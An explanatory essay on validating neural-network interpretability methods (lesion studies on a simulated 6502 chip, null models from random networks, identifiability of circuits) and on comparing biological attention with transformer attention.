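When researchers lesion a language model and conclude that certain units handle grammar, they have no known answer to check the conclusion against. Some researchers have therefore tried the same methods on machines that people designed and fully understand, and on systems that contain nothing for the methods to find, since a method that gives wrong answers there deserves less trust elsewhere.

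### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that was used in the Apple I and an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do its computing, along with all their connections. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip exactly.

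The simulated chip ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for three behaviours of an animal. Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, then started each game. They counted a behaviour as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 | 45% |
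| One game lost | 186 | 5% |
| Two games lost | 200 | 6% |
| All three games lost | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor" because lesioning it stops only that game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Donkey Kong may need a certain operation to draw its first frame when the other two games happen not to, and a fourth game might need it too. The lesion result itself is sound, and it would be the same every time because the simulation has no randomness. It shows that Donkey Kong can't start without the transistor, but not that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

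Some lesions to the chip stopped only Donkey Kong and others stopped only Space Invaders, which are double dissociations between games. But as in the reading networks that Plaut and Shallice damaged, none of the damaged parts serves only one task.

A better explanation would describe what the part computes. Suppose the lesion stops the chip from carrying a one to the next column when it adds binary numbers. Then 1 + 1 gives 0 and 3 + 1 gives 2, but 1 + 2 still gives 3 because that sum needs no carrying. A researcher who knew this could predict which sums would go wrong in any program, including untested games.

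*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a mathematical theory of when a simple description matches what a network does. It treats a lesion, or ablation, as a test of a description with only three variables: the input, the output, and a yes-or-no variable for the targeted part. A description of the adder also needs variables for the two digits, the carry and the sum, and many different descriptions of that kind would fit the same lesion result.

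Other methods also produced misleading results. The switching of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting it. The average activity of whole regions had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers also condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

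Kording and Xinyue Wang later used the same chip to test methods that infer causes from recordings, because perturbing transistors in the simulation gives the true effects. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), the effect of perturbing transistor 452 depended on when it was perturbed. The researchers suggest this is partly because the chip interacts with a separate graphics chip. A lesion at a single moment would not have shown this variation.

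### What the replies leave standing

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had already described lesioning a computer. In it, an imaginary neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks out those with a faulty display, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. The neuropsychologist has found the right part, since engineers built the card for that one job, but still doesn't know how a computer works. Jonas and Kording likewise accept that lesioning the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but see this as only a first step towards understanding.

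Neuroscientists were divided about the microprocessor study, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Some told Jonas they had thought of the experiment years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador largely agreed with the study's message. Terrence Sejnowski found the comparison misleading because brains have circuits that can replace one another, learning constantly changes their connections, and they have no software separate from their hardware.

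These differences matter less for artificial networks. A language model's weights stay fixed during an experiment, like the chip's wiring, and the same weights handle different tasks depending on the prompt, much as the chip runs different games. Networks do have redundancy, as self-repair shows, but this makes lesions harder to interpret. A fairer criticism is that the lesion test was crude, because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a first frame appeared. A graded measure, such as which pixels were wrong, might have revealed more about what each transistor does.

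In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues take the result as support for studying behaviour before neurons. They argue that neuroscientists too often treat knowing how to change a behaviour as understanding it. They borrow David Marr's example that nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Careful behavioural experiments would first break a task into its component processes, so researchers would know what to look for in the brain.

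Jonas and Kording's own suggestions are similar. They write that lesions would be more informative if the researcher also controlled which code the chip was running, or knew that processors contain adders and could search for one. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, under which researchers understand a system if they can predict the smallest intervention that would change its behaviour to another they choose. Someone who knew only the lesion results could predict how to stop Donkey Kong, but not how to make the chip add incorrectly in one particular way.

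### Using networks to test the tools

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods, but considers networks more suitable for this than a microprocessor. Like a brain, a network has many simple units that combine weighted inputs, so more of the methods apply to it. The network only has to meet a method's assumptions, even if it works differently from a brain. Similarly, researchers can apply the same analysis to two species and find that they solve a task differently.

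Lindsay wants researchers to use a method to form a hypothesis about a network and then test it with a further experiment. For example, a researcher could apply demixed PCA to a network that classifies handwritten digits in pictures with different kinds of noise. Demixed PCA looks for patterns of activity that each depend on only one factor, here either the digit or the kind of noise. The method has failed if every pattern depends on both. If the patterns separate, the researcher can remove the noise patterns from the network's activity and check whether the network classifies the digits better, as the hypothesis predicts.

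Lindsay grades the outcomes on four levels. At the lowest level, the results are impossible to interpret. At the second, they provide some intuition but don't suggest a clear experiment. At the third, they lead to an experiment, and at the highest, the experiment confirms them. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, because publishing only the successes makes a method look better than it is.

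Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network works. Researchers who know the answer may guide the analysis towards it without realising, and may build only methods that find the kinds of mechanism they already expect. That is a reasonable worry, but confirming one prediction is weaker evidence than matching a known answer, because several explanations may make the same prediction.

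Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* reports that Lindsay has since argued for such tests in a joint paper with David Bau. They expect to learn most about the tools. Lindsay has also proposed studying brains and networks in one field, and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would benefit most.

Other researchers have built networks whose workings they know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which translates short, readable programs, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can check whether a method recovers the program. Because these networks are much tidier than trained ones, Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024 trained transformers to follow a chosen circuit while preventing the other parts from affecting the output, and used them to compare methods for finding circuits. A method that fails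 on such networks is a poor choice for a large language model, but one that works on them could still fail on the larger model, where the computation may be less orderly.

Researchers can also test comparisons between networks and brains on cases where the answer is known. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced brain recordings with the activity of networks whose design they knew, and checked whether the usual similarity scores picked out the right design. The scores did not do this reliably, and the result depended partly on which pictures were used. High similarity to brain recordings is therefore weak evidence that a network is built like a brain.

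### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, some of the salmon's voxels seemed to respond to the photographs because the analysis involved so many tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 voxels and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about 500 will seem to respond even if none do. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each voxel must meet a much stricter threshold.

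*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of artificial networks have the same problem, and a deeper one. The paper begins with BERT, an early language model, given random weights so that it has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Without correcting for the number of tests, they found many correlations that appeared significant. A probe could also predict the sentiment better than chance.

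Other researchers have found plausible explanations in random networks using several more methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits. One reason is that a random network still passes on information from its input. Even with random weights, the words "awful" and "superb" produce different activity, and a probe can learn the difference.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with a null model, a system that lacks whatever the researcher is looking for. The simplest is the same network with new random weights. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ such networks and calculates

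$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which does not pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to pass that threshold if none matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper tries this test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

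| Information | Result against guessing or a simple baseline | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | All layers better by a wide margin | No layer significantly better, though later layers have a larger advantage |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb (BERT) | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places (a Pythia model) | Good even before the first layer | Final layers significantly better |

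The parts-of-speech comparison measures how much the trained layers add. A probe can learn that "the" is an article from the word's first vector alone, and random layers preserve much of this information, so the result doesn't mean that the other layers lack it.

For the places, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, from which a probe could already explain about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. The Pythia model's trained layers therefore contribute something to its representation of space, but most of what a probe finds is already in the word vectors. A fully random network would have been a weaker control because the comparison would have attributed information in the word vectors to the trained layers.

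The null model has to match the claim being tested. Options include randomising a single block, shuffling the labels, and using a checkpoint from early in training. Running a language localizer on an untrained network would be a similar check.

### An explanation as an estimate

The paper treats passing such a test as a low bar. Its larger proposal is that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as statisticians treat an estimated quantity, such as the effect of a drug. An explanation is then a simpler model that predicts what the network will do, and its error is

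$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(a_q, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network, such as what it would output if a certain head were ablated. The actual output is $a_q$, explanation $e$ predicts $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. The average is over all the questions the researcher cares about. If an explanation gets two ablations in ten wrong, and each wrong prediction counts as 1, its error is 0.2.

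Researchers would state which questions and kinds of explanation they considered. They would then report the error of the best explanation, how much the explanation changes with other seeds, data or settings, and how it compares with rival hypotheses, including null models. Many of these checks need no retraining, so they are possible for large models too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong. The researcher may have too little data, or may have considered only explanations that fit badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the researcher may have measured something other than what they claim, for example by testing whether a game still starts without a transistor and then claiming to know what the transistor is for. The paper describes having several equally good explanations as the deepest problem, because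 collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

Statisticians call a question identifiable if the observations it allows could single out one answer. The paper gives a small network for which the question is not identifiable. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To look for a circuit, a researcher keeps some of the units, sets the others to 0, and checks whether the output still equals $X$.

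| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two columns, three of the circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but A alone and B alone tie for smallest, and no rule that treats the units alike can choose between them. One laboratory could report that A computes the output and another that B does, both with faultless data. It would be more accurate to report that either unit is enough.

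Forcing each unit to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the other candidate circuits, because only the circuit with both units then predicts the network's behaviour. Adding tests can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Neuroscientists once hoped that lesions would identify the brain areas necessary for a task and that brain scans would identify those sufficient for it. But different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour, so some came to think that there may be no necessary and sufficient area for any behaviour, as *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* explains.

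The paper's claim that most common questions about networks are not identifiable rests largely on small networks, the only ones in which researchers can check every candidate explanation. Yavuz's exhaustive tests of 12 units also support the claim, since either of two separate subsets could often change the answer on its own.

Researchers who believe that a network runs one true algorithm may object that adopting the framework means giving up on finding it. But they need identifiability even more, because without it the evidence can't single out that algorithm. A more practical concern is that researchers can choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. The framework doesn't prevent this and only requires them to disclose the choice. It also excludes exploratory work, which seems right, since few researchers could list their rival hypotheses before looking at the network.

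### Six questions for one lesion

Hu and colleagues propose a series of questions that lead from a single observation to an explanation of a mechanism. Goodfire's experiment on the *Lion King* riddle, in which removing 18 units changed a Qwen model's answer from Scar to Simba, is a good test case for them.

Goodfire did not report what it put in place of the units' activity, so the lesion's effect might come from removing a constant that the model needs. A first check would be to repeat the lesion using the units' values from other riddles, which would show whether the result depends on this choice.

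The 18 units may also be the wrong thing to study, because the relevant pattern might be spread over thousands of units, of which these are a few. Hu and colleagues recommend checking neighbouring levels of description. For example, researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. A researcher could test whether a probe can still find "Simba" in the layer without the 18 units, and whether removing the whole pattern does more damage than removing those units.

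Next, the researcher has to separate the information the units contain from the information the model uses. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people categorise the object. To test this for the riddle, the researcher could replace the 18 units' activity with their activity from a riddle about a different film. If the units pass on the hero's identity, the answer should move towards the other film's characters.

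Even then, we wouldn't know what the units do. They might help the model get from Simba to Scar, or they might suppress Simba, the intermediate answer, so that the model doesn't output it too soon. Removing the units would make Simba more likely than Scar in both cases. But in the first case the raw score for Scar should fall, while in the second the score for Simba should rise and the score for Scar should stay about the same. The two cases are harder to tell apart from probabilities, because a rise in one answer's probability lowers the others.

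We also need to know how the units work with the rest of the model. Suppose the 18 units depend on an earlier group of heads that identifies Simba. Ablating the heads should then change the units' activity, and restoring that activity while the heads are still ablated should bring Scar back. If Scar doesn't return, the heads must also work through other parts of the model. Li and colleagues similarly combined interventions on one side and on both sides of the mouse brain to work out how the two sides cooperate.

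The last question is what stays the same when conditions such as the wording, film, training seed or checkpoint change. If other units do the same job in a sibling network, the explanation should refer to the steps of the computation rather than to these 18 units. Hu and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, where separate training runs find different individual features but reproducible groups of directions. Such a result would lead the researcher to reconsider the choice of object, so Hu and colleagues describe the questions as a cycle rather than a checklist.

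These questions guard well against claims like the one about the Donkey Kong transistor, which would fail the question about role. But Hu and colleagues draw them from past cases in neuroscience and AI, and do not test whether researchers who use them reach correct explanations more often. A compiled network would be a good way to test this. One team could analyse it with the questions and another without them, and both could compare their answers with the program it was compiled from.

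## Biological attention and transformer attention

An attention head and a person listening to one voice in a crowded room both give some information more weight than the rest. Psychologists had studied the human ability for decades before engineers borrowed the word "attention" for a calculation, and researchers still disagree about what else the two have in common. The comparison depends on how each is defined, and biological attention is harder to define.

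### Attention in a brain

People can take in only a small part of what reaches their senses. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked volunteers to count the basketball passes in a video, and half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, trace the usual explanation to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1958 described attention as a filter that protects a system of limited capacity. Anne Treisman later argued that the filter weakens unattended information rather than blocking it.

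Each neuron in the visual system responds to one part of the scene. When two objects appear in that part, they compete for the neuron. Recordings from monkeys show that the neuron's response to the pair usually lies between its responses to each object alone, and that attending to one object moves the response towards what that object would produce by itself. A simplified version of a model that John Reynolds and David Heeger published in 2009 describes this as

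$$R = \frac{a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2}{a_1 + a_2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the neuron's responses to each object alone, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strengths of attention to them. Suppose the neuron fires 50 times a second for a red bar and 10 times for a green one. With equal attention to both, it fires 30 times a second. If attention to the red bar is four times as strong, the rate is (200 + 10)/5 = 42, and if attention to the green bar is four times as strong, it is (50 + 40)/5 = 18. The full model adds a constant to the denominator, so attention can also strengthen the response to a single faint object. Neuroscientists call this multiplication by attention a change in gain.

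Attention can follow a person's goals or respond to striking events. In cueing experiments, which Michael Posner made popular around 1980, volunteers respond faster to a target if a cue has already indicated its location. A central arrow takes about 300 milliseconds to have its full effect, and the effect lasts. A flash at the cued location works within about 100 milliseconds, but its benefit soon fades. The signals that guide goal-driven attention come partly from the front of the brain. When Tirin Moore and Katherine Armstrong weakly stimulated the frontal eye fields of monkeys in 2003, neurons in a visual area responded more strongly to objects at the matching location, much as they do when a monkey attends there.

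Biological attention may not be a single process. People can shift attention with or without moving their eyes, and they can attend to a place or to a colour. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, cite a classification by Tsotsos with over 20 kinds of visual attention, and suggest that the word has several meanings that only context distinguishes. Saying that a transformer has or lacks attention therefore means little without specifying which kind.

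### Where the two agree and differ

| | Attention in a brain | Attention in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Small, so people miss much of what they don't attend to | All the words in the input at once, up to a fixed length |
| Competition | Objects compete for the same neurons | Words compete for a share of one weighted average |
| Control | Goals and striking events | Learned queries and keys, applied to the current input |
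| Recurrence | Later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones | No feedback within a single pass through the layers |
| Timing | Takes a fraction of a second to shift, and can shift again | A head computes all its weights in one step |
| Effect on behaviour | Faster and more accurate responses to what is attended | Depends on the head, and removing many heads changes little |

Biological and transformer attention are most alike in how items compete for weight. Reynolds and Heeger's formula is a weighted average, and so is the output of an attention head, whose weights add up to one. In both, giving more weight to one item leaves less for the others. But in a brain, signals from other areas can set the weights, as in the stimulation experiment, whereas a transformer's attention head calculates them by comparing parts of its input with one another.

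The averages also don't compete with each other. A model with 144 attention heads reading a 1,000-word text calculates 144,000 sets of weights, one for each word in each head, whereas a person has one focus of attention or perhaps a few. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transformer attention extracts relationships from the input and does not solve a problem of limited processing. That is mostly right, but a head does have a bottleneck. It can add only one short vector to each word's running sum, so if it spreads its weight over 20 words, their values blur together.

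Goals are not a clear-cut difference between biological and transformer attention. Zhao and colleagues describe the allocation of attention in transformers as entirely data-driven, and Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that goals can't affect a vision transformer because information flows only forward through it. This is true of a network that receives only a picture, but a vision-language model also receives instructions as text input, and these can change its attention weights.

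*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares human priority maps, which show which parts of a picture people prioritise, with maps from Qwen and Gemma models. A model's map resembled the human map more when the model and the people had the same goal. In Gemma, the combination of the two goals accounted for about 40% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for the model's goal alone. When the target object is in the picture, the similarity may show only that the model can find it. Pictures without the target are a stricter test because the model must rely on where such objects usually are.

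A person following a goal has to keep it in mind, while a model can refer back to the instructions, which remain in its input, as it processes each later word.

Biological and transformer attention differ more clearly in recurrence and timing. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe pictures, letting the training change the part that processes the picture. They compare this to signals from the front of the brain that modify visual processing. But the brain's signals act while a person is looking and affect the attended place, whereas training changes the network's responses to the whole picture and then leaves them fixed.

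A language model does have another kind of loop, since each word it writes becomes input for the next. Engineers can also build in shifts of attention, though a standard transformer does not have to work this way. *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (Vaishnav, 2023) describes a network that generates its own queries, attends to one part of a picture after another and stores what it selects in a memory. It learned visual reasoning tasks from fewer examples than networks without these features.

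A large attention weight does not guarantee a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a word whose value vector has length 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 to a word whose value vector has length 1. The second word contributes about 11 times as much to the output, although a picture of the weights would suggest that the first contributes more.

### Four claims of increasing strength

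In *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Two people who add 27 and 15 perform the same computation, but they use different algorithms if one adds columns and carries a one while the other counts up from 27. A pocket calculator could use the first person's algorithm with different physical parts.

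| Claim | Marr's level | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brains and transformers share the word "attention" | None | The history of the word |
| They share a function | Computational | Both select information, for comparable reasons and with comparable benefits |
| They share an algorithm | Algorithmic | The same intermediate steps, and the same consequences when researchers change a step |
| They share a physical mechanism | Implementational | Parts that correspond one to one and act on each other in the same way |

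Taken literally, the last claim is false, because transformers run on computer chips and have no neurons or chemical signals. A weaker version could be true of a simulation whose units corresponded to particular types of neuron and whose connections corresponded to particular pathways, but nobody designed transformers that way.

Similar behaviour is evidence of a shared function, but several algorithms can produce the same behaviour. A person who adds by counting up gives the same answers as one who adds column by column. Their response times would help to distinguish them, since counting takes longer for larger numbers, but a third method could also slow down with larger numbers. Psychologists have the same problem with visual search. In some searches, each extra object slows people down. This could happen because people check objects one at a time, as researchers long inferred, or because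 they examine all the objects at once with limited resources.

Correlated activity doesn't show that two systems use the same algorithm either. If both process the same picture, they will both respond to its edges, faces and bright spots, so their activity will be correlated even if they use this information differently. In the microprocessor, the switching of some transistors followed the brightness of a pixel they had no direct part in setting.

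### A memory limit in a small transformer

In an N-back task, people see a series of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one N steps earlier. Most people find the task much harder as N grows. Earlier work found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse as N grew, although each series had only 24 letters, far fewer than the models can read at once. Some psychologists attribute the human limit to a shortage of attention rather than storage, and Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, tested whether attention heads could similarly cause the models' limit.

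They trained small transformers on the task, 50 for each value of N. In those with one layer and one head, the head gradually learned to give more weight to the letter N steps back. Accuracy fell as N rose, and the attention weights became more spread out. They measured the spread by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Two weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, and two equal weights have an entropy of 0.69. Gong and Zhang conclude that dispersed attention leads to the drop in accuracy, and compare it to selective attention in the brain.

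Attention to the right letter and accuracy both rose during training, but this correlation does not show that one caused the other. Researchers could test the explanation by forcing the trained head to concentrate on the letter N steps back and checking whether accuracy improves.

A short calculation suggests that perfectly focused attention would not solve the task in this network, which has no feed-forward blocks. If the head put all its weight on the letter N steps back, the score for "match" would be the sum of a number $f$ that depends on the current letter and a number $g$ that depends on the earlier one. Suppose the network answers "match" when this sum is positive. For the letters B and K, $f(B) + g(B)$ and $f(K) + g(K)$ must both be positive, so all four numbers add up to more than zero. But $f(B) + g(K)$ and $f(K) + g(B)$ must not be positive, so the same four numbers can't add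 up to more than zero. These requirements contradict each other, so the network must have varied its attention weights depending on whether the letters matched, which Gong and Zhang's explanation leaves out.

Most of the transformers with more layers or heads scored above 95% at every N, with slight declines, so the clear limit is mainly a property of the smallest network. A transformer can therefore have a limit that resembles the human one, but this result gives little reason to think the two limits have the same cause.

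### Grouping and recall

Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that vision transformers do not share even the function of human attention. They reason from the attention formula that a head gives more weight to image patches with similar features and then makes those patches more alike. This is how relaxation labelling, a computer vision method, groups parts of a scene, except that the transformer performs only one round of it per layer. In their experiments, several families of vision transformers grouped shapes by features such as colour. They also tested the networks on pictures in which one item differed from all the others. Such an item immediately catches a person's eye, but the attention modules generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background.

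The experiments are better evidence than the argument from the formula, because a head compares a query with a key, and training can make them very different. Suppose a yellow patch has the features (1, 0) and a blue patch (0, 1), and a head uses these features as keys but swaps the two numbers to make queries. The yellow patch's query is then (0, 1), which scores 0 with yellow patches and 1 with blue ones, so the head links unlike patches. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. In many vision transformers, the early layers attended more to similar patches, but they point out that attending to dissimilar patches can supply useful context. Grouping therefore seems to describe some heads well, mostly early ones, but not transformer attention in general.

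Induction heads are another exception, because they attend to the word that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In 2024 Li Ji-An and colleagues compared them with human episodic memory, the memory for particular events. When people recall a list of words in any order, each word they recall tends to be one that appeared near the previously recalled word in the list, and more often after it than before it. Induction heads have a similar forward bias. The researchers showed that the context maintenance and retrieval model, a standard psychological model of this kind of recall, has a structure similar to that of an induction circuit. They also found heads in pretrained language models whose attention scores resembled the recall model's predictions. Ablating these heads impaired the language models' ability to learn from earlier text.

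This is one of the more serious attempts to show a shared algorithm, because it compares steps as well as results and includes an ablation. But it compares transformers with a model of human recall, which is itself a hypothesis based mostly on behaviour. The model also has adjustable settings, so a good fit is less surprising. The ablation shows that language models use these heads, but not that people recall words in the same way. A stronger test would derive a new prediction from the induction circuit, such as an unusual error after two similar lists, and check it in people.

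### Visual search in current models

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three Google models whether a picture contained a solid yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a yellow cube. Each picture contained between 4 and 256 objects. When the target was the only yellow object, people found it quickly regardless of the number of objects, and the models made errors on fewer than 5% of the pictures. When other objects shared the target's colour or shape, the task became harder for both people and models as the number of objects increased.

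Across 18 types of picture, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82. The researchers still conclude that the underlying computations differ significantly, and the separate results for pictures with and without the target support this. People were more accurate when the target was absent, and in all but the easiest searches they took longer to report its absence than its presence. The models couldn't take more time and often seemed to default to one answer. In one of the hardest conditions with cubes, they were almost always right when the target was absent but missed it up to 79% of the time when it was present. In another condition, they tended to answer "present". Averaging the error rate over both kinds of picture hides this, because a model that always answers "absent" is wrong half the time, as is one that guesses.

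The models also differ from people in search strategy. In one condition with 128 objects, a yellow square appeared among 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In another, the display also included blue circles, which left only 42 yellow circles. The second condition was more varied, but it was easier for people and harder for the models. People probably looked only at yellow objects, so they had 43 to check instead of 65. The high correlation therefore mostly shows that the same pictures are difficult for both, not that both search in the same way.

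These were inexpensive models, all from one company, and they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested stronger ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Models have no natural response time, so Wick counted the tokens they used for reasoning before answering. Both models were 98% accurate when searching for a red T among 32 letters that included other red letters and Ts of other colors. GPT-5.5's token counts correlated with human response times (r = 0.73). Opus 4.8 used only about five tokens per picture, so its counts gave little information about its search.

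| Search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts | Cost of each extra letter, T present | Cost of each extra letter, T absent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 milliseconds | 25.7 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |

People spend more time per letter when the target is absent because they have to rule out more of the display. Wick emphasises that the models reversed this pattern. But the reversal didn't hold when all the letters were black and the model had to find a T among Ls. In that task, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 more tokens for each extra letter when the T was absent and 3.8 more when it was present, the same order as in people. The reversal seems to be specific to some tasks, so it can't be a general sign that the model doesn't search item by item.

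Reasoning tokens also change what the study can show about attention heads. A model that writes 400 tokens before it answers runs its whole network 400 times, and each run can use what the previous ones wrote. If the model searches step by step, the steps probably occur across these runs rather than within a single attention layer. Any resemblance to human search would then belong to the whole system, of which attention heads are one part.

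### Interference from the wrong information

In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a text version. When the word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word itself in 37.6% of conflicting cases, compared with 4.2% for people. This gap was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion weights.

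*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found a similar weakness with the flanker task, in which the right response depends only on the middle letter of a string. If X and C require one key and B and V another, the string XXCXX is easy because all its letters call for the same key, but XXBXX is harder. The models were nearly perfect on the easy strings and got about 40% to 60% of the hard ones right. In *CogBattery*, however, the models' interference in this task reliably exceeded people's only among the 18 models that did well enough on the easy strings. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) measured how much a word's usual meaning interfered, as in the Stroop task, when a prompt gave small models a new meaning for the word. The interference was weakest when the new meaning was the opposite of the usual one and strongest when it was arbitrary.

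These effects run in the same direction as the human ones, which psychologists often explain as failures of attention. But Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, produced a Stroop effect in a quite different network, made up of a map of meanings and a map of words. Connections within the maps combined the influence of the colour and the competing word over time, and the interference appeared as a side effect of adjusting the network to respond as fast as possible. A Stroop effect is therefore poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

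Current text versions also lack the time pressure and key press that are essential to the human task. People usually get conflicting trials right but take longer, while a model that answers immediately can only show the difficulty as errors. Comparing accuracies may therefore exaggerate how much weaker the models' control is.

### Attention maps, gaze and brain activity

Attention weights can be drawn as a map over a picture and compared with where people look. Kewenig and Lampinen (2023), in *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, showed short film clips to people and models and asked how likely a certain word was to come next. When the scene contained helpful clues, attention maps from two transformers explained up to 70% of the variation in gaze between participants. This suggests that people and models find the same parts of a scene informative,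 though it doesn't show that they select those parts in the same way.

How closely model attention matches human attention depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Christian and colleagues trained four models to describe pictures, combining each of two ways of processing the picture with either a transformer or an LSTM, an older recurrent design, to write the description. They compared the models' attention maps with the gaze of 49 people. The agreement between maps and gaze was 81% to 89% of the agreement between two people for the LSTM models, and 47% to 74% for the transformers.

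But the LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 parts of each picture, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The maps were compared by rank correlation, which considers only the order of the values. If people give three parts of a picture 80%, 15% and 5% of their gaze, a map with weights of 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332 matches them perfectly. The human benchmark was also low, with an average correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27 between two people's maps. In one of the two tasks, a simple program that marks unusual parts of a picture did about as well as the best model.

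The researchers also used the attention maps to predict brain scans. They had expected the best predictions for the parietal cortex, which helps control where attention goes, but the maps predicted this area worst and did better in areas that process edges and objects. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the volunteers in the scanner had kept their eyes on the centre of each picture and done a memory task. Still, the poor prediction in the parietal cortex should count somewhat against the analogy, since a good one would have counted as support.

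### The best case for the analogy

Graziano's group, which tested attention schemas in transformers, argues that such differences matter less than they seem. Farrell and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may be quite different but hold that, in both brains and transformers, attention selects some features to have more influence on later processing, and therefore on behaviour. A model of an agent's attention would then help predict its behaviour, whether the selection comes from competing neurons or from attention heads.

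This is a good argument for the group's purpose, because the claim that a model of attention is useful requires only a system whose selection strongly affects its behaviour and changes in ways that can be learned. The system's material doesn't matter.

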